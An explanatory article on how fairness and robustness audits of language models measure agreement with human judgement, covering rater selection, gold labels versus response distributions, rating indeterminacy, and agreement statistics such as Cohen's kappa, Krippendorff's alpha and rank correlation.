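# Measuring how well language models match human judgement in fairness and robustness audits

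## What these audits compare and the terms they use

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. People now use these models to moderate comments, advise patients and answer customers. An audit is a formal check on how a model behaves in such work. In a fairness or robustness audit, the auditor often collects people's judgements on a set of cases and measures how closely the model matches them.

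### Audits and the tests inside them

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing as a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties, and communicating the result to the people concerned. A governance audit examines the company that builds the model, a model audit examines the model before release, and an application audit examines a product that uses it. Comparisons with human judgement belong mostly to model and application audits.

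An audit includes an evaluation, which is the test that someone runs on the model. *Audit Cards* (2025) divides an evaluation into designing the method, running it and publishing the results, and uses the term "audit" only when an organisation does this systematically. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit more strictly for developers of the most capable models, requiring an outside party to verify the developer's safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information.

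By that standard, most of the studies that supply the metrics are not audits. Their researchers sent questions to a model and counted the answers. An auditor can still use this method, often without access to the model's internals. A "black-box" fairness audit, as *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes it, needs a set of queries, the model's decisions on them, and a fairness metric that the auditor estimates from those decisions. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits of small classifiers and found that more queries and computing power improved estimates of the gap between two groups more than access to the model's internals did. This result is only suggestive for language models. New York City, California and the European Union have recently passed laws on audits or related assessments, but Goyal and colleagues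 point to a lack of clearly defined standards for what makes an audit effective.

### Fairness and robustness

*Group fairness* means that some statistic of the model's decisions is about equal across social groups. Suppose a moderation model wrongly removes 12% of the harmless comments that women write and 5% of those that men write. The model fails if the chosen statistic is the rate of false alarms. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) leaves the choice of statistic open and calls it "subjective and contextual". The choice matters because the statistics can conflict. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) explains that if the outcome correlates with group membership and the predictions are imperfect, a model cannot accept qualified people at the same rate in every group and also have its acceptances and its rejections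 each be correct equally often across groups.

*Individual fairness* means that similar people get similar treatment. Two loan applicants with the same income, debts and repayment record, for example, should have nearly the same chance of approval. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) makes this precise by requiring that the difference between two people's chances be no larger than the distance between them on a scale of similarity chosen for the task. Whether treatment counts as fair therefore depends on the scale, which Dwork and colleagues concede will in practice most likely be society's best current approximation to the truth.

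*Counterfactual fairness* comes from the same paper by Kusner and colleagues. Under this definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. A simpler version for text changes only the words that name the group. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) reports a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely. Two texts that are identical except for the group they mention form a counterfactual pair. Some pairs should get different answers, though. "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums, unlike "That's so straight", so a rule that forced equal scores on the two could harm the group it was meant to protect.

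*Robustness* means that a model's answer stays the same after an edit to the question that doesn't change the right answer. "My chest has hurt since Monday" and "I've had chest pain since Monday" should lead to the same medical advice. Models often fail this test even when nobody is trying to trick them. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that paraphrasing leaves overall accuracy fairly stable but changes many answers to individual questions. An auditor who looks only at the average will miss these changes. *Brittlebench* (2026) found similar sensitivity to altered prompts across several families of models.

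Tests of counterfactual fairness and tests of robustness both edit the text and check whether the model's answer changes. Garg and colleagues treat counterfactual pairs as a special case of the altered inputs that robustness researchers use. The tests differ in why the edit should not matter, and a formula cannot supply that reason. People have to decide which error rate counts, which applicants are alike, which pairs deserve equal scores and which rewordings keep the meaning. Human judgement enters an audit through these decisions and also as the standard the model is meant to match.

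### Three comparisons that share a name

Researchers use "alignment with human judgement" for at least three different measurements.

One kind of audit compares **a model's verdicts with people's verdicts**. It might test whether the model takes down the comments that people would take down under the same policy. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* compared the judgements of 1,854 people with those of models that received a hate speech policy and a series of simulated posts. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts about fairness itself. In a set of puzzles, 150 people had each received a share of a pirate treasure and said whether the share was acceptable or whether they would rather swap it. Each model then answered the same questions in the same order. The models' answers matched those of the corresponding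 person between 55% and 67% of the time, and the larger reasoning models did no better than the small ones.

Another compares **reactions with reactions**. It might ask whether a model changes its advice when a patient describes the same symptoms in a more anxious tone, even though a physician would not. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrote patient cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the tone more colourful or more uncertain. Physicians and five models then decided whether the patient could stay at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the rewrite, the physicians' average accuracy changed by 0.8 percentage points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures illustrate the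 method better than they describe current systems.

These audits measure human reactions to irrelevant edits because people, who ideally wouldn't react to them, sometimes do, even where models do not. In an earlier study, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students read patient cases in several formats. The students recommended fewer tests and more self-care when a language model had turned the case into a conversation or a summary. The models' recommendations did not shift in this way.

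A model can match human verdicts on a set of cases without matching how those verdicts change when the cases are edited. On the unedited cases in *Sense and Sensitivity*, GPT-4o scored 91.7% against the physicians' majority vote, slightly above the 90.5% that individual physicians averaged. Its accuracy dropped by about ten points under the colourful tone, which an audit of only the unedited cases would not have detected.

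The remaining comparison is between **an AI judge's scores and human scores**. An AI judge is a language model that rates the outputs of the model under audit in place of human raters, usually because there are too many outputs for people to read. The comparison tests whether the judge gives a chatbot's replies the same bias ratings that people would. In *AccessEval* (2025), a benchmark for disability bias, the rank correlation between judges and people ranged from 0.78 to 0.86, where 1 means that both ranked the replies in the same order. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found the same general trend in both sets of scores, but the human scores covered a narrower range. People rated bias higher than the judge did where the judge's score was low, and slightly lower where it was high, a difference that can decide whether a model passes if the audit has a pass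 mark.

This comparison tests the judge used to assess the chatbot. A judge can agree closely with people that a chatbot's replies are badly biased, so a high agreement score for the judge doesn't show that the chatbot is fair. If a report gives only "85% agreement with humans", readers can't tell whether the figure describes the judge or the chatbot.

### Basic vocabulary

An *item* is one text, case or model output that people and a model both judge. A *rater* is a person who judges items; many papers say "annotator". The raters' judgements together are the *human reference*, which the auditor scores the model against.

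That reference can be a single answer or a distribution of answers. Han and colleagues give the example of a treasure question on which three people out of four accept their share and one does not. The auditor can reduce this to a *gold label*, a single answer treated as correct, which under a majority vote is "acceptable". Or the auditor can keep the *response distribution*, the percentage of raters who gave each answer, which here is 75% and 25%. A model that always accepts the share matches the gold label every time but agrees with only three quarters of the people. Over the whole set of puzzles, DeepSeek-70B matched 63% of individual human answers and 82% of the most common ones.

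Response distributions can also differ between groups of raters. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) tests how well people and models can estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a given comment toxic. If a model matches one group's judgements more closely than another's, the difference is a *group gap*. This is easy to confuse with a failure of group fairness, which concerns the people affected by the decisions rather than the people whose opinions the model reproduces.

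*Chance agreement* is the agreement two raters would reach without any shared judgement, because of how often each uses each label. If two raters each flag 10% of comments at random, they both flag a comment 1% of the time and both leave it alone 81% of the time, so they agree on 82% of comments. Raw percentage agreement can therefore be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the other. Coefficients such as Cohen's kappa correct for this, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an AI judge and human raters who checked model replies for rule violations agreed 86.7% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.71.

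### Where the metrics came from

These methods predate language models. Kappa comes from annotation research, where psychologists, social scientists and medical researchers needed to know whether two people had filled in a questionnaire or coded a case the same way. The practice of reporting the spread of answers instead of only the most common one comes from survey research. The title of a paper on language models, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, poses survey research's question in almost the same wording. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025), which compares 75 models' value priorities with human benchmarks, cites that paper.

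The tests with edited inputs come from adversarial testing, in which researchers look for small changes that make a classifier go wrong. This work began with images, and most image studies assume that slightly altering the picture doesn't change the correct label. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) warns that this assumption often fails for text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021), people who checked edited texts judged that 94% of the supposedly harmless edits kept the meaning. Among texts with riskier edits, only 39% still made sense and fitted their original label.

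Vision research also supplied a way to compare mistakes. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) argued that two systems can be right equally often for quite different reasons, and that one should check whether they fail on the same items. They adapted kappa to measure this and called the result error consistency. They found that different image-recognition networks made very similar errors. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, the networks' errors overlapped with people's barely more than expected by chance.

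### No standard metric

No single metric is standard, even among researchers who ask nearly the same question. *EUDAIMONIA* checks its judge with percent agreement and kappa, while *AccessEval* relies mainly on rank correlation. One of the two triage studies uses changes in accuracy, and the other uses mutual information (how much the answer to the original text reveals about the answer to the edited one). Geirhos and colleagues left correlation out of their analysis because it does not measure agreement. For example, a judge that always scores two points above the human raters has a perfect rank correlation with them but never gives the same score. The choice of metric can also change how models compare. In Han and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-70B and Gemini-2.5-Flash are half a point apart when the auditor counts matches with individual people, and eight points apart when the auditor counts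 matches with the most common answer.

So the auditor has to choose, and it helps to make the choices in this order:

1. Name the decision under audit, the property in question (a kind of fairness, or robustness) and the comparison that bears on it.
2. Decide whose judgements count, collect them, and either combine them into gold labels or keep the response distributions.
3. Score the model's agreement with the human reference, overall and for each group of raters.
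4. Ask people which edits should not matter, then measure how far those edits move the model and how far they move people.
5. If an AI judge does any of the rating, test it against human raters before using its scores.
6. Check that the score is stable and measures what it claims to, then report it with its uncertainty, the model version and the date.

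## Choosing, collecting and combining the human judgements

The auditor has to decide what the human judgements are for before recruiting raters. The same judgements can serve as a target for the model, a comparison point, or a check on the test items, and the requirements for raters differ with each use.

### What the judgements are for

Suppose the model under audit moderates comments. The auditor could ask 50 raters which comments break the rules and count how often the model agrees with them. The raters' answers are then the *target*, and every mismatch counts against the model. This use requires the most accurate and impartial raters, because their mistakes and prejudices become part of the standard.

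The auditor could also swap "gay" for "straight" in each comment and measure how much the readers' ratings and the model's ratings each change. This uses the readers as a comparison point without assuming that they are right. If their ratings move by 5 points, that helps the auditor interpret a 12-point shift in the model's ratings.

The auditor could instead ask raters whether the edited comments still make sense, and discard the ones that don't before testing the model. This is a *validity check*. Raters who do only this check need to know the dialect of the comments well, but they don't have to represent the public.

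The same group of raters can provide both the target and the comparison point. *Sense and Sensitivity*, the study of medical triage, used the physicians' majority vote as the target and the change in individual physicians' accuracy after a rewrite as the comparison point. An audit report should keep the two separate, because a hospital could easily misread a comparison such as "the model shifts no more than physicians do" as a passing result.

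### The objection that people discriminate

If recruiters mark down applicants with foreign names, a model that does the same will agree with them closely. A model can therefore get a higher agreement score for the behaviour that a fairness audit is meant to detect.

Ratings of offensive language support this objection. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five contained swearing, and five used African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The participants then filled in questionnaires about their attitudes, including an established scale of racist beliefs. Those who scored higher on that scale rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51, where −1 is a perfect inverse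 relation) and less racist (−0.57). They were also slightly more likely to rate the posts in African American English as racist (0.09), though these contained no anti-Black content or swearing.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts. Sap and colleagues compared these ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, the detector's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in racist beliefs. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), and Sap and colleagues describe the analysis as a pilot. If the difference is real, an auditor who happened to recruit more people high in racist beliefs would have reported better agreement for the same detector.

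One response is to set the norm before collecting ratings. The auditor writes down, for example, that the model must remove attacks on a group and must leave dialect and swearing alone, then trains raters to apply that rule even if they dislike the dialect. This works best when a law or published policy already supplies the rule, and less well when the rule needs interpretation. Sap and colleagues point out that some hate speech datasets are biased against African American English even though their raters followed detailed definitions.

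Using experts doesn't remove the problem either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental-health experts rated an AI system's responses on several factors. Only about 27% of the variance in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. Agreement was lowest on boundaries and ethical disclaimers, which bear directly on safety. The experts disagreed in consistent ways because they worked from different clinical frameworks. Anyone writing a norm for these ratings would have had to use their own judgement to choose between those frameworks.

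Another response is to ask the people the decisions affect. Black readers have a better claim than white readers to say whether an anti-Black post is offensive, and in the 15-post study they rated such posts somewhat more offensive (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5). But to the researchers' surprise, Black and white raters did not differ reliably on how offensive the posts in African American English were, so a person's identity is an imperfect guide to how they will judge. The people affected can also disagree among themselves or have opposed interests, as the writer of a comment and its target often do. And they sometimes lack the relevant information. A rejected loan applicant can say that the process felt unfair but usually can't see how the lender treated other applicants.

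The most modest response is to use human data only as a comparison. The auditor reports that people's ratings moved by 5 points and the model's by 12, without claiming that 5 is acceptable. This avoids treating prejudice as correct, but the auditor still needs a norm from outside the human data to judge whether the model is acceptable. A model that moved by 4 points would be less biased than the raters but might still be too biased to deploy.

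For a fairness audit, a norm fixed in advance seems the best default of these, provided that affected people help write it. Putting the norm in writing lets other people dispute the moral choice before the results come in, though it doesn't make that choice any easier.

### One label or the whole spread

Raters will still disagree after the auditor has decided whose judgements count. The auditor then has to choose whether to reduce the raters' responses to a single gold label or keep the full distribution.

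One reason to use a single label is that much disagreement between raters is just error. People misread, get tired and click the wrong button. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five raters is right 94% of the time. A moderation system also needs a single answer, because it has to either remove a comment or keep it. Finally, a single label gives a plain result that a regulator or a customer can check.

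There is also evidence that raters' demographics matter less than early studies suggested. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analysed a dataset in which six people judged whether each English or Spanish tweet was related to sexism. A statistical model separated the influence of the raters' gender, age, ethnicity, education and region from that of the tweet. Demographics accounted for about 8% of the variance, and the tweet's content mattered far more. The paper also describes earlier findings on the question as mixed.

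One reason to keep the spread of judgements is that a majority vote corrects only independent mistakes. Suppose raters who don't know a dialect share a misreading of it, so that each is right 40% of the time. The majority of five is then right 32% of the time, and adding more such raters makes the label less accurate. Majority voting also discards minority views by design. If 20% of the raters belong to the group that a comment insults, and all of them find it offensive while nobody else does, the gold label is "not offensive", the same as for a comment that nobody minds.

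With the usual three to five raters per item, an auditor can hardly see such patterns. *DICES Dataset* (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety; Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has enough ratings to show them. Its more balanced part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in twelve combinations of age group and ethnicity. They asked every rater to judge every conversation, so differences between groups can't come from the groups having seen different conversations. The researchers dropped 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

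In DICES, which group of raters agreed most with one another depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did on a measure of inter-rater reliability, while White raters did so on two measures of how concentrated the answers were.

The 8% figure can be reconciled with the strong correlations in *Annotators with Attitudes*. Mohammadi and colleagues measured demographics, whereas Sap and colleagues' strongest correlations were with beliefs. Sap and colleagues also chose posts on which they expected people to differ and averaged each person's ratings over several posts, which removes much of the noise. An average over thousands of tweets can be small even if groups differ sharply on a few contested ones, which may be the ones that matter for a fairness audit.

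The dispute is about how much of the disagreement is noise, and nobody has a reliable way to tell. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from careless rating, poor task design and bad items. It therefore makes sense to store every individual rating with an anonymous rater identifier. The auditor can still compute a majority label from these ratings, which would be lost if only the label were kept. Even when each comment requires a single decision, the auditor doesn't have to score the model only against single labels. The auditor can report accuracy on the comments where nearly everyone agreed, and use a distance between distributions for the contested ones.

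### When one rater finds two answers reasonable

Both sides of that dispute usually assume that each rater has one answer per item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They study how to test AI judges against human raters, but the problem they describe affects any human ratings used as a reference. A comment such as "Typical, you people always do this" might be a slur or a joke between friends, so a careful rater who doesn't know the context could reasonably answer either "toxic" or "not toxic".

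Most rating tasks use *forced choice*, in which the rater must pick one answer. The alternative is to ask for a *response set*, meaning every answer that the rater considers reasonable. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), breaks the path from a rater's opinion to the recorded answer into steps:

1. The rater has a stable response set, which contains the answers they would consistently endorse if they worked carefully.
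2. Through inattention, the rater may miss one of those answers or endorse a wrong one. The result is the observed response set.
3. If the task is forced choice, the rater picks one answer from that set.
4. The auditor combines the answers of all the raters.

In symbols, the forced-choice distribution for an item is

$$O = F\,(E\,\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ gives the share of raters who hold each stable response set, $E$ gives the chance that a rater with one set reports another by mistake, and $F$ gives the chance that a rater with a given set picks each answer when forced to choose one.

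Take ten raters who all find both answers reasonable for comment A, and who make no errors. When the task forces them to choose, eight pick "not toxic" and two pick "toxic", perhaps because people hesitate to accuse a stranger. Now take comment B, for which eight raters find only "not toxic" reasonable and two find only "toxic" reasonable. The four ways of combining the answers give these records:

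| What the auditor keeps | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, majority label | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| Forced choice, distribution | 80% not toxic, 20% toxic | 80% not toxic, 20% toxic |
| Response sets, share endorsing each answer | 100% not toxic, 100% toxic | 80% not toxic, 20% toxic |
| Response sets, answers that at least half endorse | Both | Not toxic |

Under forced choice, the two comments look identical even to an auditor who keeps the whole distribution. Collecting more forced-choice ratings would not help. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no errors, nobody can recover response sets from forced choices unless the task offers a separate option for every combination of answers. For a yes-or-no question, adding an option such as "could be either" fixes this.

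Whether the auditor scores AI judges against the majority label or the response sets can change which judge they pick. Suppose that, on comment A, one judge endorses both answers but picks "toxic" when forced to choose one, while another endorses only "not toxic". The majority label is "not toxic", so the first judge is wrong by that measure and the second is right. But the first judge matches the raters' response sets exactly, while the second misses one of the two answers and has a mean squared error of (1² + 0²)/2 = 0.5. If a platform wants to block every comment that at least half of its users could reasonably call toxic, only the first judge would block comment A.

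Rater error does less damage in this example. If two of the ten raters read too quickly and overlook the "toxic" reading, the share who endorse it falls from 100% to 80%, and the platform's decision stays the same. In simulations in the earlier version of the paper, rater error also affected the choice of judge less than forced choice did, even when raters reported the wrong response set 30% of the time, because the errors distort the standard for all the judges alike. However, the errors considerably distorted estimates of how common toxic content was.

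#### The toxicity case study

The earlier version also tried the method on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments with toxicity ratings. Five commercial language models acted as judges. Each original rater had given only one answer, so the researchers had to assume what share (β) of those who did not pick "toxic" would also have accepted that label. They varied β from 0 to 0.4.

If 20% of raters called a comment toxic, the share who would endorse "toxic" is 0.2 + 0.8β, where β is the share of the remaining raters who would also endorse it. The total is 20% if β is 0, 44% if β is 0.3 and 52% if β is 0.4. With a cut-off at half of the raters, the comment changes from acceptable to toxic between β = 0.3 and β = 0.4. Across the dataset, raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated number of toxic comments.

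The usual method, which counts matches with the majority label, selected Claude Sonnet 3.5 at every value of β. This was the right choice at β = 0, where Sonnet made the same allow-or-block decision as the raters on 61% of comments, more than any other judge. At β = 0.3, Sonnet matched the raters' decisions on 55% of comments, about 34% fewer than the best judge, Mistral Small, which matched them on 84%.

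That result depends heavily on the assumed β. Mistral Small agreed with the raters on only 6% of comments at β = 0 and on all of them at β = 0.4. A judge that called nearly every comment toxic would produce the same pattern. To show that 0.3 was plausible, the researchers calculated β for the judges themselves. It was 0.32 for Sonnet and 0.44 for Mistral Small, but between 0.04 and 0.11 for the other three. β values calculated from language models are weak evidence about what the human raters would have accepted.

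The final version of the paper tests the argument more broadly, on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges selected by the usual validation performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. In an example from Guerdan's code repository for the paper, forced choice ranked the best judge, o3-mini, fourth. Newer models have replaced all of these judges, but the mechanism doesn't depend on which models an auditor compares.

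The mathematical model assumes that all raters make errors at the same rate and resolve ambiguity in the same way when forced to choose, a limitation that matters particularly for fairness audits. Sap and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this assumption. If conservative and liberal raters both see two readings of a post but tend to choose different ones, an auditor who relies on the model could mistake a difference in habit for a difference in opinion. Asking each group directly for response sets avoids the problem.

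### Practical choices

#### Which people to ask

Whose judgements to collect depends on how they will be used. If the judgements are a target, the auditor should be able to say why these people have the authority to set it, whether because they use the product, the decisions affect them, or they know the field. The choice can change the result a great deal. In-house safety experts also labelled the 350 DICES conversations, and they disagreed with the majority vote of the 104 raters on 34% of them. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority called them safe, and the reverse happened for 4%. A model that matched the majority vote perfectly would therefore have looked far too lenient to the experts.

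Demographic quotas are a reasonable start, but Sap and colleagues recommend recording attitudes too. Their larger study used one question per attitude, which adds little to the length of a survey. Sap and colleagues recruited only in the United States, as did Aroyo and colleagues for the 350 conversations. An auditor therefore can't use either reference to learn how a model would fare with readers in Nigeria or India.

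#### How many raters per item

If the auditor wants a stable average, a standard formula from psychology, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the number of raters. Let $r$ be the correlation between two individual raters' ratings of the same items. The reliability of the average of $k$ raters, meaning its expected correlation with the average of another $k$ raters, is

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

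For the mental-health experts, $r$ was about 0.27. The average of three such raters has a reliability of 0.53, the average of nine has a reliability of 0.77, and reaching 0.90 takes 25 raters. The number of raters needed varies with the task and with how the auditor presents it. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how people rate meaning, a reliability of 0.90 would have taken about 14 raters per item when raters saw the items alone and 25 to 29 when they saw them in context.

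Researchers can estimate $r$ from a small pilot. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark in which people rate drawings made by language models, estimates $r$ from ratings of a first batch of 30 drawings. It then computes the number of raters needed for a reliability of 0.75, which is $3(1-r)/r$ rounded up. Because a pilot of that size gives an uncertain estimate, it uses the lower end of the plausible range for $r$, which leads it to collect 12 ratings per drawing for each question.

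A reliable average can still mislead. If half of a large group rates a comment 1 and the other half rates it 5, the average will be close to 3 every time, even though nobody rated it 3. The formula treats all disagreement as noise, so it suits an auditor who has good reason to want a single number.

Collecting a few ratings per item instead of one brings a large gain. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on a single rating differed from the whole population's on 30% of items. Moving from one rating to three improved the choice of AI judge more than changing the agreement metric did. Giving raters an option for every combination of answers helped about as much, since one rating per item with these options did as well as three without them.

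#### How many raters per group

Comparing groups takes many more people. If half of a group finds a comment toxic and the auditor asks five of its members, the estimate has a margin of error of about 44 percentage points either way. With 22 members, roughly the size of the main ethnic groups in DICES, the margin is still about 21 points, and reducing it to 10 points takes 96 people. Averaging over hundreds of items narrows these margins, so an auditor needs far fewer people per group to measure a gap across a whole test set than to measure one on a single item. Sap and colleagues relied on this in their larger study, where each of the 571 posts had six raters: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people. With so few raters per group, the study could find patterns across the posts but could not draw conclusions about any one of them.

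Raters also have habits that carry over from item to item, such as general strictness. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated significance tests with and without these habits. Including them raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. An auditor who ignores these habits will therefore tend to recruit too few raters.

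#### What instructions to give

Raters need to know whether to report their own reaction or apply a rule. Sap and colleagues asked for personal perceptions because they wanted to study how people differ. An auditor who tests compliance with a written policy should give raters the policy. If the instructions mix the two, the auditor can't tell which one an answer reflects, since a rater may find a comment offensive but think the policy allows it.

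Raters should be able to choose "more than one answer is reasonable" or tick several answers. An "unsure" option is not a substitute, because a rater can be sure that a comment has two readings. According to Guerdan's repository, ticking several answers may even be easier for raters on yes-or-no questions, because they don't have to settle on one, though it may take longer when there are many options. If a forced-choice dataset already exists, about 100 items rated both ways are enough to estimate the response sets for the rest reasonably well.

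When a task has several questions, the auditor also has to decide how to combine each person's answers. In DICES, a single "yes" to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems made a rater's overall rating "unsafe". Requiring two "yes" answers would have produced fewer unsafe ratings from the same data.

#### Pay and working conditions

The DICES raters took a median of two minutes per conversation. At that rate, 104 people would need about 1,200 hours in total to rate 350 conversations each, and the auditor should budget a fair hourly wage for that time. Sap and colleagues paid above the minimum wage, asked for explicit consent and got approval from their ethics board. Payment per item rewards speed, and Aroyo and colleagues treated very fast ratings as a sign of inattention. They flagged raters who often finished in less than half, a third or a quarter of the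 median time, and those who gave every conversation the same label.

Such filters can remove reliable raters, since a fast rater may be experienced and someone who calls everything safe may mean it. The auditor should set the rules for removing raters before seeing how they change the model's score, and should check whether they remove more people from one group than from another. In DICES, the researchers removed 6 of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latine raters. Raters also spend hours reading abuse, so the DICES consent form warned them that the conversations were adversarial.

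## Scoring agreement when each item has one human answer

The simplest way to compare a model with gold labels is *raw agreement*, the percentage of items on which the model's answer matches the gold label. It works well enough when the labels are about equally common, but not when one is rare.

Suppose people call 10 of 100 comments toxic. Model A flags none, so it agrees with people on the 90 harmless comments, or 90% of the total. Model B flags 10 comments, 6 of which people also called toxic. It wrongly flags 4 and misses 4, so its agreement is 92%. Model B's agreement is only two percentage points higher, even though it finds 6 of the 10 toxic comments and Model A finds none.

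### Cohen's kappa

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the chance agreement. For each label, the auditor multiplies the share of items that people gave that label by the share that the model gave it, then adds up the products to get $p_e$. For model A this is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90, the same as its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0. For model B it is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so its kappa is 0.10/0.18 = 0.56. Kappa is suitable when two judges sort the same items into unordered categories.

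Real audits also show gaps between raw agreement and kappa. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people who marked errors in the work of AI agents agreed on 86.8% of 714 decisions, but their kappa was only 0.47. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) compared three language models that labelled treatment recommendations. The average kappa between them was 0.12, even though raw agreement was high in one category, where nearly all the labels were the same.

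A single kappa doesn't show which label has low agreement, so it helps to also report agreement on each label. *Positive agreement* is twice the number of comments that both judges flag, divided by the total number of flags from both. Model B's is 12/20 = 0.60 and model A's is 0. The same calculation for "not toxic", called *negative agreement*, gives 0.96 for model B and 0.95 for model A, so almost all the difference between the models is in the toxic comments.

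### How kappa depends on how common a label is

Take a model that gives the right label to 90% of toxic comments and 90% of harmless ones. Its raw agreement with people is 90% on any set of comments, but its kappa is not constant:

| Share of comments that people call toxic | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 90% | 76% | 0.59 |
| 1% | 90% | 88% | 0.14 |

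The low kappa in the last row reflects the model's many false alarms. Among 1,000 comments of which 10 are toxic, it flags 108, and 99 of those flags are wrong. But kappas from datasets with different shares of toxic comments aren't comparable, which matters for fairness audits. If people call 10% of one group's comments toxic and 1% of another's, the model has kappas of 0.59 and 0.14 for the two groups, although its error rates are identical. An auditor who compares groups should therefore report the error rates next to kappa.

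The same problem affects the verbal scales that many papers use to interpret kappa. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) quotes the best-known scale, by Landis and Koch, which calls agreement fair from 0.21 to 0.40, moderate from 0.41 to 0.60, substantial from 0.61 to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. On this scale, the agreement of the model in the table would be substantial, moderate or worse than fair, depending on the comments.

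Pooling different tasks can also inflate kappa. In the same paper, a classifier and an AI judge labelled answers on two sheets, one with two possible labels and one with five. Their kappa was 0.00 on the two-label sheet and 0.19 on the five-label sheet, but 0.31 when the calculation treated all seven labels as a single set. Neither could give a label from the wrong sheet, but the pooled formula assumes this could happen by chance, so it counts the absence of such mismatches as agreement beyond chance. An auditor with several tasks should compute kappa for each task separately.

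### Several raters, graded scores and rankings

*Fleiss' kappa* applies the same correction to more than two raters. For each item, the auditor calculates the share of rater pairs who agree. If two of three raters call a comment toxic, one of the three pairs agrees. The average over all items is $p_o$, and $p_e$ comes from how often the whole panel uses each label. Fleiss' kappa works well for measuring agreement among people when every item has the same number of raters, but it's a poor way to score a model. If the auditor adds a model to a panel of ten people, only 10 of the 55 pairs include the model, so even a very bad model would hardly lower the result.

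For ordered answers, *weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used it for scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, so 0 against 0.5 counted as a smaller disagreement than 0 against 1.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is the most flexible of these coefficients. It allows any number of raters, missing ratings, and either categories or numerical scores:

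$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between any two ratings in the whole dataset. For categories, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. For numerical scores, it is usually the squared difference.

Alpha estimates chance agreement from all the ratings pooled together, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each judge's own label frequencies. In the toxicity example, model B's alpha is 0.56, like its kappa, but model A's is −0.05. Model A's alpha is negative because its ratings and the human ratings are 5% toxic when pooled, and two judges who each flagged 5% of comments at random would agree slightly more often than the 90% observed.

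*Rank correlation* compares only the order of the scores. Spearman's version, for $n$ items without ties, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. It ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones.

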